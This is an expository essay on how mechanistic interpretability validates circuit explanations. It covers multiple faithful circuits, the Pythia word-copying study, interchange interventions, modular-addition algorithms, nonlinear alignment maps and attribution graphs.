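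They also show how to get a monotonic test. The circuit has to match the model under every replacement from some region that includes the tested inputs, and the region has to include every mixture of its own replacement values. For the XOR network, this would mean letting each node outside the circuit take either of its normal values independently of the others. Flipping any one of v₁ to v₅ flips the output, so a circuit that lacks any of them fails. Only {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} and the whole network still pass. The stricter test removes nearly all of the ambiguity, but any circuit that passes it has to include at least five of the six nodes.

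### What the proofs cover

Most tests of a circuit use a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a circuit's output stays within a set distance of the model's throughout a continuous region, such as all images that differ from a given image by at most a small amount. They pair the circuit with a copy of the full network and use verification software to check that no input in the region pushes the two outputs further apart than that distance. A similar proof covers the replacement values given to the parts of the network outside the circuit.

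Hadad and colleagues tried this on small image classifiers trained on four datasets. Depending on the dataset, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling inputs stayed faithful under small changes to the image. All the circuits found with proofs stayed faithful, and they were only slightly larger. However, a proof-based search on CIFAR-10 took about 50 minutes on average, compared with a quarter of a second for sampling. They say that verification software can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

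One way to approximate the smallest faithful circuit is to look for blocking sets. A blocking set is a group of parts from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. If the test is monotonic, the smallest collection with a member from every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit. Under the stricter test of the XOR network, each of the five necessary nodes is a blocking set by itself, so the smallest faithful circuit contains all five.

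These proofs show that a circuit is faithful and minimal, but not that it is unique. Two circuits can tie for smallest, as in the earlier toy network with twins, where the circuit can use either twin. The proofs also cover only the regions around particular images, not every image a person would put in the same class.

### Which circuit does the intact network use?

A circuit that can do a task by itself may not be the one the intact network uses. In the intact XOR network, v₃ cancels v₂ and v₅ cancels v₄, so {v₂, v₄} can compute the output only after an experimenter silences v₃ and v₅.

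The same reasoning supports both {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} as the mechanism, because v₂ to v₅ cancel out and so do v₁, v₃ and v₅. But flipping either v₁ or v₂ in the intact network reverses the output. This counts against both circuits, because {v₂, v₄} leaves out v₁ and {v₁} leaves out v₂, and flipping anything outside the whole mechanism should make no difference.

Hadad and colleagues don't apply the philosophers' theories, but it is fairly clear how the definitions apply. If the phenomenon is that the output follows x₂, then v₁, v₄ and v₅ are causally between input and output on the path reading, because changing x₂ changes each of them and each affects the output. The nodes v₂ and v₃ depend only on x₁, so they are standing conditions for this phenomenon.

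No De-Coupling also includes v₂ and v₃, because changing either one alone can change the output. It therefore selects {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}, if we leave aside the step that combines the nodes and don't force v₆ to a value it never takes. Each theory selects one of the 16 faithful circuits, but neither selects {v₁} or {v₂, v₄}.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying words

Makou and colleagues found a similar problem in real language models while testing whether a model uses different circuits for rare and common words. Each of their prompts contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. In four of the conditions, all the words come from a single frequency band, and in the fifth they are sampled according to how often they occur in the training data. They ran ACDC three times per condition, with new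 words each time, on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

In the largest model, most of the difference between circuits for different word-frequency bands was ordinary variation between runs. Circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37, where 1 would mean identical, and circuits from the same band averaged 0.39. Only 21% to 27% of the connections found for a band appeared in all three runs. The circuits had looked specialised because overlap between bands was low and because, in the four larger models, those for rare words contained more connections.

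The circuits also worked on words from other bands. In the largest model, they gave the right answer on 88% of prompts from their own band and 86% from the others. But transfer was uneven. Circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. This asymmetry did not appear in a second task, subject-verb agreement, where circuits again differed in structure but transferred well.

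Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. Connections that appeared in all five recovered much less, from 71% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. One would expect this if several connections can substitute for each other, because each search would keep only some of them and few would appear in every circuit. Keeping only the parts that every search finds can therefore leave out much of a mechanism.

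Makou and colleagues call the apparent differences "phantom specialization". One of their arguments is that adding a band's own connections to the core shared by all five conditions helps other bands almost as much as that band. In the largest model, the gain was 75.6 points on the band itself and 73.3 on the others. These figures are puzzling because Makou and colleagues say elsewhere that connections found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. In every model, the gain matches the entire difference between the core and the full circuit. The experiment may therefore have added all of a circuit's connections outside the core, including many shared with other bands, which would explain why those bands improved too.

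Another test swapped the residual stream at the end of a prompt between bands. In the four larger models, the output then followed the prompt that supplied the new state at least 94% of the time, as it did for swaps within a band. These swaps worked best in late layers, when the model may already have computed much of the answer. They show that the model stores the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but not that it computes the answer in the same way.

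The heads are better evidence for a common mechanism. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head belong to the core found in every condition. Removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to less than 0.5% in the other six. If the model had a separate, complete mechanism for each band, or several independent mechanisms for copying in general, removing one circuit should sometimes have left another working.

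Makou and colleagues report results that directly support two explanations for the variety of circuits: the search is unstable, and several subgraphs can perform the same function. They consider it possible that the models also contain independent pathways, but say that showing this would require ablating several circuits.

Under causal betweenness, a connection lies between prompt and answer if it carries influence from one to the other in the intact model, whether or not ACDC kept it, so the 75 circuits aren't rivals. ACDC deletes a connection because the circuit that remains at that point works well enough without it, which isn't evidence that the connection is unused in the intact model.

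Under No De-Coupling, whether any of these circuits is complete depends on which replacement values count. The Pythia circuits mostly keep working when the replacement values come from corrupted prompts, but in the largest models accuracy falls to near chance when the replacement value is zero. If setting components to zero is a legitimate test, those circuits are incomplete. If only normal values count, several circuits may pass, and the theory then includes any connection that belongs to at least one smallest coupled set.

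### Scoring connections or whole components

A circuit's score also depends on what the experimenter leaves intact. Suppose a head sends its output to 100 later components and the search selected only one of these connections. In an edge-level evaluation, the experimenter keeps that connection and replaces what the head sends along the other 99. In a source-level evaluation, the experimenter keeps all 100, because the head is the source of at least one selected connection. Makou and colleagues say that most circuit studies work at the level of sources or whole components.

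In the largest Pythia model, the core shared by all five conditions gets 12% of prompts right at the edge level and about 97% at the source level, an inflation of 85 points. In the smallest model, the inflation is 22 points.

These figures describe the shared core, which is missing many connections, so they don't mean that published circuits score 85 points too high. The full circuits in the largest model reach 88% at the edge level, and source-level evaluation could add at most 12 points.

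Source-level evaluation is reasonable if a researcher claims only to have found the right heads, but it can't support a claim about how those heads connect. Two circuits with the same heads but different connections keep the same parts of the model intact under this evaluation, so they always get the same score.

### Could the method detect two real mechanisms?

Finding no functional difference between circuits is weak evidence unless the method can detect differences that exist. Makou and colleagues therefore built a task with two known mechanisms. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the query or ignore the rest of the prompt and give an answer memorised during training.

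Seven of ten small transformers learned both rules during training. In six of these, ablating attention heads impaired copying but not recall of memorised answers, while ablating MLP blocks did the reverse. Before any circuit search began, this double dissociation established that the two rules used different parts of the model.

| Comparison | Average overlap of connections | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
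| Circuits for the same rule | 0.79 | Nearly 100% |
| Circuits for different rules | 0.21 | 58% when tested on the other rule |

Random circuits of these sizes would overlap by about 0.14. An accuracy of 58% is also not much better than guessing, because the test compares only the two rules' answers. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are this distinct.

A pretrained model might have mechanisms that share most of their parts and differ only slightly. In the main experiment, the transfer test could reliably detect an advantage for a circuit's own band only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. ACDC also kept or deleted each connection at all prompt positions at once, so it could not distinguish circuits that use the same connection at different positions.

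### One mechanism or several useful descriptions?

Some researchers think that a network has a correct explanation that can be found. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract, so there is a fact about how well an explanation fits. Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, wants researchers to show that circuits are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. He admits that every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests available, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

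Finding several faithful circuits doesn't refute this position. The XOR network has 16 of them, but there is only one set of facts about what changing each node does. A better test reduced the 16 to two, which supports Gao's call for stronger tests. However, the results do undermine the inference that a circuit is the mechanism because it passed a test.

Different circuits may also implement the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to detect this without first identifying the algorithm. They make variants of a model by altering parts outside its circuit, then check whether the model's internal representations resemble those of its variants more than those of another model. If not, they conclude that the two models share an algorithm.

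Sun and Toneva tested this on 600 transformers built to implement six known algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs that sorted the list in different ways scored 0.43 on average, and pairs in which one model sorted and the other counted scored 0.01. But to make the variants, they need to know which parts of a model lie outside the circuit, and that is uncertain whenever several circuits pass the same tests.

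Williams and colleagues reject the idea of one true decomposition. They note that biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real one, and they recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. This is a good reason to accept descriptions in terms of both heads and features, but it doesn't settle the choice between {v₁} and {v₂, v₄}, which divide the network in the same way. By the standard Williams and colleagues recommend, neither is a complete account, because each gives a wrong prediction about the effect of changing a node it leaves out.

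Neel Nanda and others at Google DeepMind turned away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the problem they want to solve, and advise starting with the simplest methods and adding complexity only when those fail. If the task is to copy words from one frequency band, it hardly matters which of that band's circuits a researcher uses. The choice matters more when the inputs change. A circuit from the more common bands may do well on those bands but still fail on more than a quarter of prompts with rarer words. Most of the sampled image circuits failed under tiny changes to the image.

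Joshi and colleagues think that causal inference can help pragmatists say when success on a proxy should carry over. On their view, evidence identifies a class of explanations that the experiments performed so far can't distinguish. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, replacing all the outside nodes with values from a single input can't distinguish the XOR circuit {v₁} from the five-node circuit, but replacing them independently can.

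### Should authors have to state their assumptions?

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose that authors should say in their publications whether they are making a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions it needs, test at least one, and explain what would follow if the assumptions failed. For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three assumptions: the circuit includes every causal pathway, patching doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits, and the measure captures the behaviour of interest.

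To show that current practice falls short, they examined ten prominent papers. None had a section on the assumptions needed to support a causal claim, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a good score on a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating those assumptions, and three more partly did so. In a larger audit of 30 papers, two people found no such section. They counted 19 or 26 papers that substituted a score for an argument, depending on how they resolved disagreements.

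The audits are weak evidence. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. The coders of the 30 papers saw only abstracts and basic publication details, so they would probably have found no dedicated section even if every paper had one. The coders also agreed only 57% of the time about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu acknowledge most of these limits and say their case rests on the logic of causal claims, not on how common the problem is.

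That logic is sound, but researchers shouldn't list completeness as an assumption when they can test it. If Wang and colleagues had assumed that their 26 heads were complete, they would have missed their most informative result. The rule is more useful for assumptions that an experiment can't check by itself, such as which replacement values count. Under it, someone who proposes {v₁} as the whole mechanism of the XOR network would have to say that the other nodes may change only together. A reader could then see that changing v₂ alone refutes the claim.

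## From a list of parts to what the parts do: the mapping requirement

A list of heads would not be a mechanism even if every search returned the same heads, because a mechanism also needs activities and organisation. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which presents a method for testing explanations, gives an example from a small transformer that classifies whether the brackets in a string balance. The parts are three attention heads, 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1. The proposed explanation is that 1.0 and 2.0 check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, while 2.1 checks that no bracket closes before it opens. From this explanation, but not from the list of heads alone, we can predict that 1.0 and 2.0 will accept "())(" and 2.1 will reject it.

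*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: breaking a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Circuit discovery mostly covers the first step. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) similarly requires an explanation to identify both the algorithm (the "what") and the places in the network that carry it out (the "where").

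### Kaplan and Craver's requirement

Philosophers of neuroscience have a standard for the match between the two. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, call it the model-to-mechanism-mapping constraint, or 3M. A set of equations that fits a behaviour explains it only if:

- **Variables:** the variables in the equations correspond to the mechanism's components, or to their activities, properties or organisation.
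- **Dependencies:** where the equations make one variable depend on another, a causal relation between components corresponds to that dependency.

Read strictly, the mapping requirement rules out any variable that stands for nothing in the mechanism. But in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, Ross (2015) quotes a much weaker version from another of Kaplan's papers, which requires only that at least one variable and one dependency correspond to something real. The weak version tests whether a model explains anything at all, but a claim that a circuit explanation is complete needs to meet something close to the strict version.

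Ross objects to the constraint itself. Neurons with different ion channels can fire in qualitatively the same way, and neuroscientists explain this with equations that deliberately leave out the molecular detail. She thinks these equations explain the shared behavior without mapping onto any neuron's parts. This seems right when the question is why many different systems behave alike, which someone might ask about induction heads. But a circuit is a claim about how one network produces its answers, and that is hard to explain without the mapping.

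Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a similar demand of explanations of networks. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. Matching activations is not quite enough, though. In the earlier toy network, B always has the same value as the input, so an explanation in which the output depends on B would match every activation and still be wrong. Only an intervention can show that the output does not depend on B.

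### Testing the mapping by swapping values

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

The main test of a mapping is an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the algorithm and the network on one input, but sets a variable in the algorithm and the matching part of the network to the values they would have on another input. If the mapping is right, the algorithm and the network should still produce the same output.

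Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. Someone proposes that a component P holds a + b, and that the network then adds c. To test this, an experimenter runs the network on a base input (1, 2, 3), whose answer is 6, and a source input (4, 5, 6), then copies P's activation from the source run into the base run. If the proposal is right, P now holds 4 + 5 = 9, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12.

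| What P really holds | Network's output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| b only, with a arriving by another route | 1 + 5 + 3 = 9 |
| Nothing that later parts use | 6 |

Ordinary activation patching would show that P matters in both of the first two cases. The interchange distinguishes them because the algorithm predicts a particular answer, not just a change. Researchers repeat the interchange for many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps where the network's output matches the algorithm's. They still have to decide which correspondences to test, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that testing the wrong ones can miss a structure that is there.

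Causal scrubbing swaps many activations at once, choosing swaps that should change nothing if the hypothesis is right. Redwood Research's example is a network that answers whether either of the first two numbers in its input is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that parts A and B check the first and second numbers, part D combines the results, and part C is irrelevant. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activations on these inputs should be interchangeable. C's activation can come from any input. Working back from the output, the method replaces every activation with one chosen at random from those that are equivalent under the hypothesis. If the network then does much worse, the hypothesis leaves something out.

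Passing is weaker evidence. As Redwood Research acknowledges, the test checks only whether the explanation sorts inputs into the right groups. "A is on when the first number is greater than 3" and "A is on when the first number is 3 or less" sort them into the same groups. A hypothesis on which every detail of every activation matters permits almost no swaps, so it passes even though it explains nothing. Scrubbing, like resample ablation, also cannot expose a standing condition, because every replacement comes from another input.

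### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock, on which three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with a single layer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those quickly but took around 10,000 passes through them to get the other pairs right. They then worked out how it does so:

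1. The embedding places each number n on a circle, as the pair cos(wn) and sin(wn), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
2. The attention heads and the MLP block combine the two inputs to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is right.
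4. The network does this for several values of k and adds the scores.

A twelve-hour clock with k = 1 gives a simple example. Ten o'clock is at 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87. Three o'clock is at 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The cosine of the sum of the two angles is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the sine is −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, which is one o'clock.

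The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours, twelve and two, score almost as high, at 0.87. A second circle with k = 5 puts neighbouring numbers 150° apart, so the neighbours score −0.87 on it. Adding the scores from the two circles gives the right answer 2, its neighbours 0, and the highest-scoring of the other numbers 1. The real network uses five circles.

The weights support this account. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each circle, capture nearly all of the matrix that turns MLP activations into logits, leaving a remainder under 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along those directions, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) explain 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single circle.

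Nanda and colleagues ran two kinds of ablation, and the second is better evidence of which parts produce the output. In the first, they removed individual frequencies from the final logits. Removing any of the five raised the loss, a measure of error, and removing everything else lowered it by 70%. But editing the logits shows only what the output contains, not which parts produced it. In the second, they intervened inside the network, on the MLP activations. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, while removing only those directions raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that blind guessing would give.

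So the network gets its answer from the ten directions, and the rest of the activations slightly increase the loss. An explanation of the network's exact loss would have to include those other activations, but they hardly matter for explaining its correct answers, since the original loss was already about 0.00000024.

I would call the second step the least explained, if only because the evidence consists mostly of formulas that fit the neurons.

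Replacing the 433 neurons with those formulas raised the loss by only 3%, but a formula that fits a neuron's output does not show how the network multiplies.

### One circle, two algorithms

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer used the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. A version with constant attention also placed the numbers on circles but used a different algorithm, the Pizza, which differs at the multiplication step.

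The Pizza starts by averaging the two points. On the twelve-hour clock, the midpoint between ten and three lies at 15°, and the midpoint between seven and six lies at 195°. Both pairs add up to one o'clock, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on, like finding the right pair of opposite slices. This requires an absolute value instead of a multiplication, and an MLP block can compute an absolute value more easily.

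The two algorithms give different scores:

- **Clock:** cos(w(a+b−c))
- **Pizza:** |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The Clock always gives the right answer a score of 1. The Pizza gives it 0.97 for seven plus six but only 0.26 for ten plus three, because the midpoint of two distant numbers is near the centre. For numbers exactly opposite each other, such as nine and three, every answer scores 0, so the scores don't identify the right one. Real networks overcome this by using several circles. The Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

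Zhong and colleagues used these differences to identify the algorithms. The score of the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the two inputs in the constant-attention network, but mostly didn't in the standard one. The output's sensitivity to the two inputs was also almost identical in the constant-attention network (99% similarity, compared with 33% in the standard one), as one would expect if it begins by averaging them. After they isolated a circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's logits, and the Clock formula explained 75%. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have looked like decent support for the Clock.

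In Kaplan and Craver's terms, the two accounts share many variables but differ in their dependencies, so finding circles in the embedding supports both. Some circles may not belong to the mechanism. The Pizza network had three more circles in its embedding that reached only 16.7% accuracy by themselves and played no significant role in its predictions, much like B in the toy network.

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes axioms that would catch this kind of mistake. They require an interpretation to approximate what the network computes *compositionally*, meaning that it must get the steps and their combination right as well as the final answer. The paper applies the axioms to a well-known earlier study and to a transformer that solves 2-SAT, a logic puzzle in which every condition offers two alternatives. For modular addition, this would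 mean checking the embedding, the combination step and the readout separately, then together.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a common description for networks whose circuits look different. This proposal is compatible with the results of Zhong and colleagues, because two networks can share an algorithm at one level of detail and differ at a finer one. Whether the finer difference matters depends on the contrast being explained. It is irrelevant to why the answer is one o'clock rather than two, but it helps explain why the network's output is less confident for ten plus three than for seven plus six.

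Whether researchers find a pattern in a network can depend on which variables they look for. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly every frequency, with no readable pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the method of analysis. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. Multiplying 2 by 6 therefore amounts to adding the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵, or 5. This matches the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Once the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, the network's embedding used only a few frequencies, and the algorithm was again addition on a circle.

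### If any map will do

Relabelling the numbers made a real structure visible, but a sufficiently elaborate relabelling can make a structure appear where there is none. Networks often spread a quantity over many neurons, so researchers use an alignment map to convert activations into new coordinates. They swap one coordinate between two runs and convert the result back. Distributed alignment search uses only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear ones.

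Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, *any* algorithm for a task maps perfectly onto *any* network that solves it, given four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
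- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.

The rough idea is that the input can be recovered exactly from any activation. A powerful enough map can therefore look up which inputs took part in a swap, compute the algorithm's answer itself, and choose an activation that makes the network output that answer.

Sutter and colleagues then showed that such maps can be learned. They used the indirect-object task and an algorithm whose one intermediate variable records the order of the names. In Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task, a non-linear map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training.

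The result for random models is especially damaging to the test, because a model that cannot do the task has no mechanism for it, so a perfect score can't mean the test has found one. Checking first that the model can do the task would avoid this mistake, but it wouldn't help with a trained model, where the theorem applies to the wrong algorithms as well as the right one.

Several replies come from Sutter and colleagues themselves. The theorem guarantees that a map exists but not that it will work on new inputs. When they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. Testing on new names is therefore an easy way to reject some spurious maps, though the maps did generalise to new examples built from familiar names.

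Another reply is to allow only linear maps. Their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did, as one would hope from a measure of what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot justify the intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task too. And there is good evidence that networks represent some things non-linearly, which a linear map would miss.

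Cao and Yamins offer a less arbitrary restriction. According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), their revised constraint, 3M++, allows only the kinds of transformation that relate one individual to another within a species. If a linear map is enough to match one brain to another, it should also be enough to match a model to a brain. For networks, the equivalent would be to allow only the kinds of map that relate copies of a model trained from different random starts. This is appealing because researchers can measure those maps, but it assumes that the copies use the same algorithm. Researchers should probably check this assumption, because networks can learn either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm for the same task.

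Researchers can run the same search on a network with random weights and report both scores, whatever maps they allow. If the random network scores as high as the trained one, the result is little evidence about the trained network.

### Graphs of a substitute model

In a large language model, nobody can list the candidate algorithms in advance. Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, start from features instead. The researchers train a substitute for the MLP blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the blocks' outputs with few features active at a time, which tends to make the features easier to interpret. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the reconstructed MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

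In an 18-layer model, the substitute built from the largest transcoder gave the same top prediction as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore fix the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values in the original model, and add an error term at every layer and position equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong there. The corrected substitute then reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would make up the difference for any set of features.

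The graph shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the logits. Error terms appear as nodes with no inputs, since nothing explains them. Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on these error nodes. Suppose the answer gets 80% of its input from a feature F and 20% from an error node, and F gets 75% of its input from the words of the prompt and 25% from another error node.

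- **Replacement score:** the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the answer without starting at an error node. Here it is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%.
- **Graph completeness:** the average share of each node's input that comes from something other than an error node, weighted by the node's influence on the answer. Here it is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75)/1.8, or about 78%.

Graph completeness is more forgiving, because it gives credit for a partly explained step even if the path behind it leads to an error. Both scores measure the substitute, and neither could show, for example, why an attention head attended to a particular token, because the attention patterns are fixed, as they are in RelP. Graph completeness involves no ablation, so it has little to do with the completeness score that Wang and colleagues used.

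The researchers therefore also tested their graphs by intervening on the original model. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph contains features for Texas between the prompt and the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and added features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is close to an interchange intervention and is much better evidence than either score, because the graph predicted a particular new answer.

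However, the researchers often suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their normal values, partly to compensate for features that capture only some of the mechanism. This is a reasonable way to test whether a direction affects the answer, but it fails Matching because the component never takes such values when the model is working normally. The researchers also reported that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

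### Can part of a substitute be part of the original?

Read literally, the first condition of Craver's 2007 criterion excludes a transcoder feature, because the feature is not part of the original model. But each feature describes a pattern that it reads in the residual stream and directions that it writes in the MLP outputs. These are in the original model and are possible constituents.

The description can have accurate values and still get the dependencies wrong. Suppose that in the original, a first block outputs x and a second block copies that output. A substitute could use a single cross-layer feature to read x and write both outputs directly, and it would match the original on every input. But if an experimenter sets the first output to 0, the second output drops to 0 in the original and stays at x in the substitute. The substitute here satisfies the first half of Kaplan and Craver's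 constraint but fails the second.

So each feature and each arrow belongs in the explanation of the original model only if experiments on that model support it. The Dallas experiment provides this support for one step of one graph. Barez and colleagues connect circuits of this kind with research from the 1990s that extracted finite automata, simple machines with a fixed list of states, from recurrent networks. There too, an extracted machine could give the same answers as the network but compute them differently.

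### Models trained to be readable

Another option is to do without a substitute. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each part had only a few connections. They then pruned each model to the smallest set of parts that could still do a given task, replacing every other part with its average value. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar performance on general text.

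One circuit closes a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron becomes active at any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the predicted mark. Each variable is a part of the model and each dependency is a weight, so this explanation comes about as close to satisfying the strict version of 3M as that of any published circuit.

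The circuit isn't necessarily complete. Mean ablation can hide a standing condition here too, and a pruned circuit may leave out a component that duplicates one it keeps, as some of the circuits in *Sparse Transformer* seem to have done.

The larger difficulty is that sparse models take a lot of compute to train relative to their capability, so the models people use are dense. An explanation of how a sparse model closes a string explains a dense model only if the two work alike. The OpenAI researchers began to connect the two by training "bridges", which translate activations between a dense model and a sparse one. A bridge is another alignment map, so it needs the same controls. One could change "double" to "single" in the sparse model, carry the change across the bridge, and see whether the dense model closes the string with the wrong mark. One could then train a bridge to a dense model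 with random weights and see whether that bridge works just as well.
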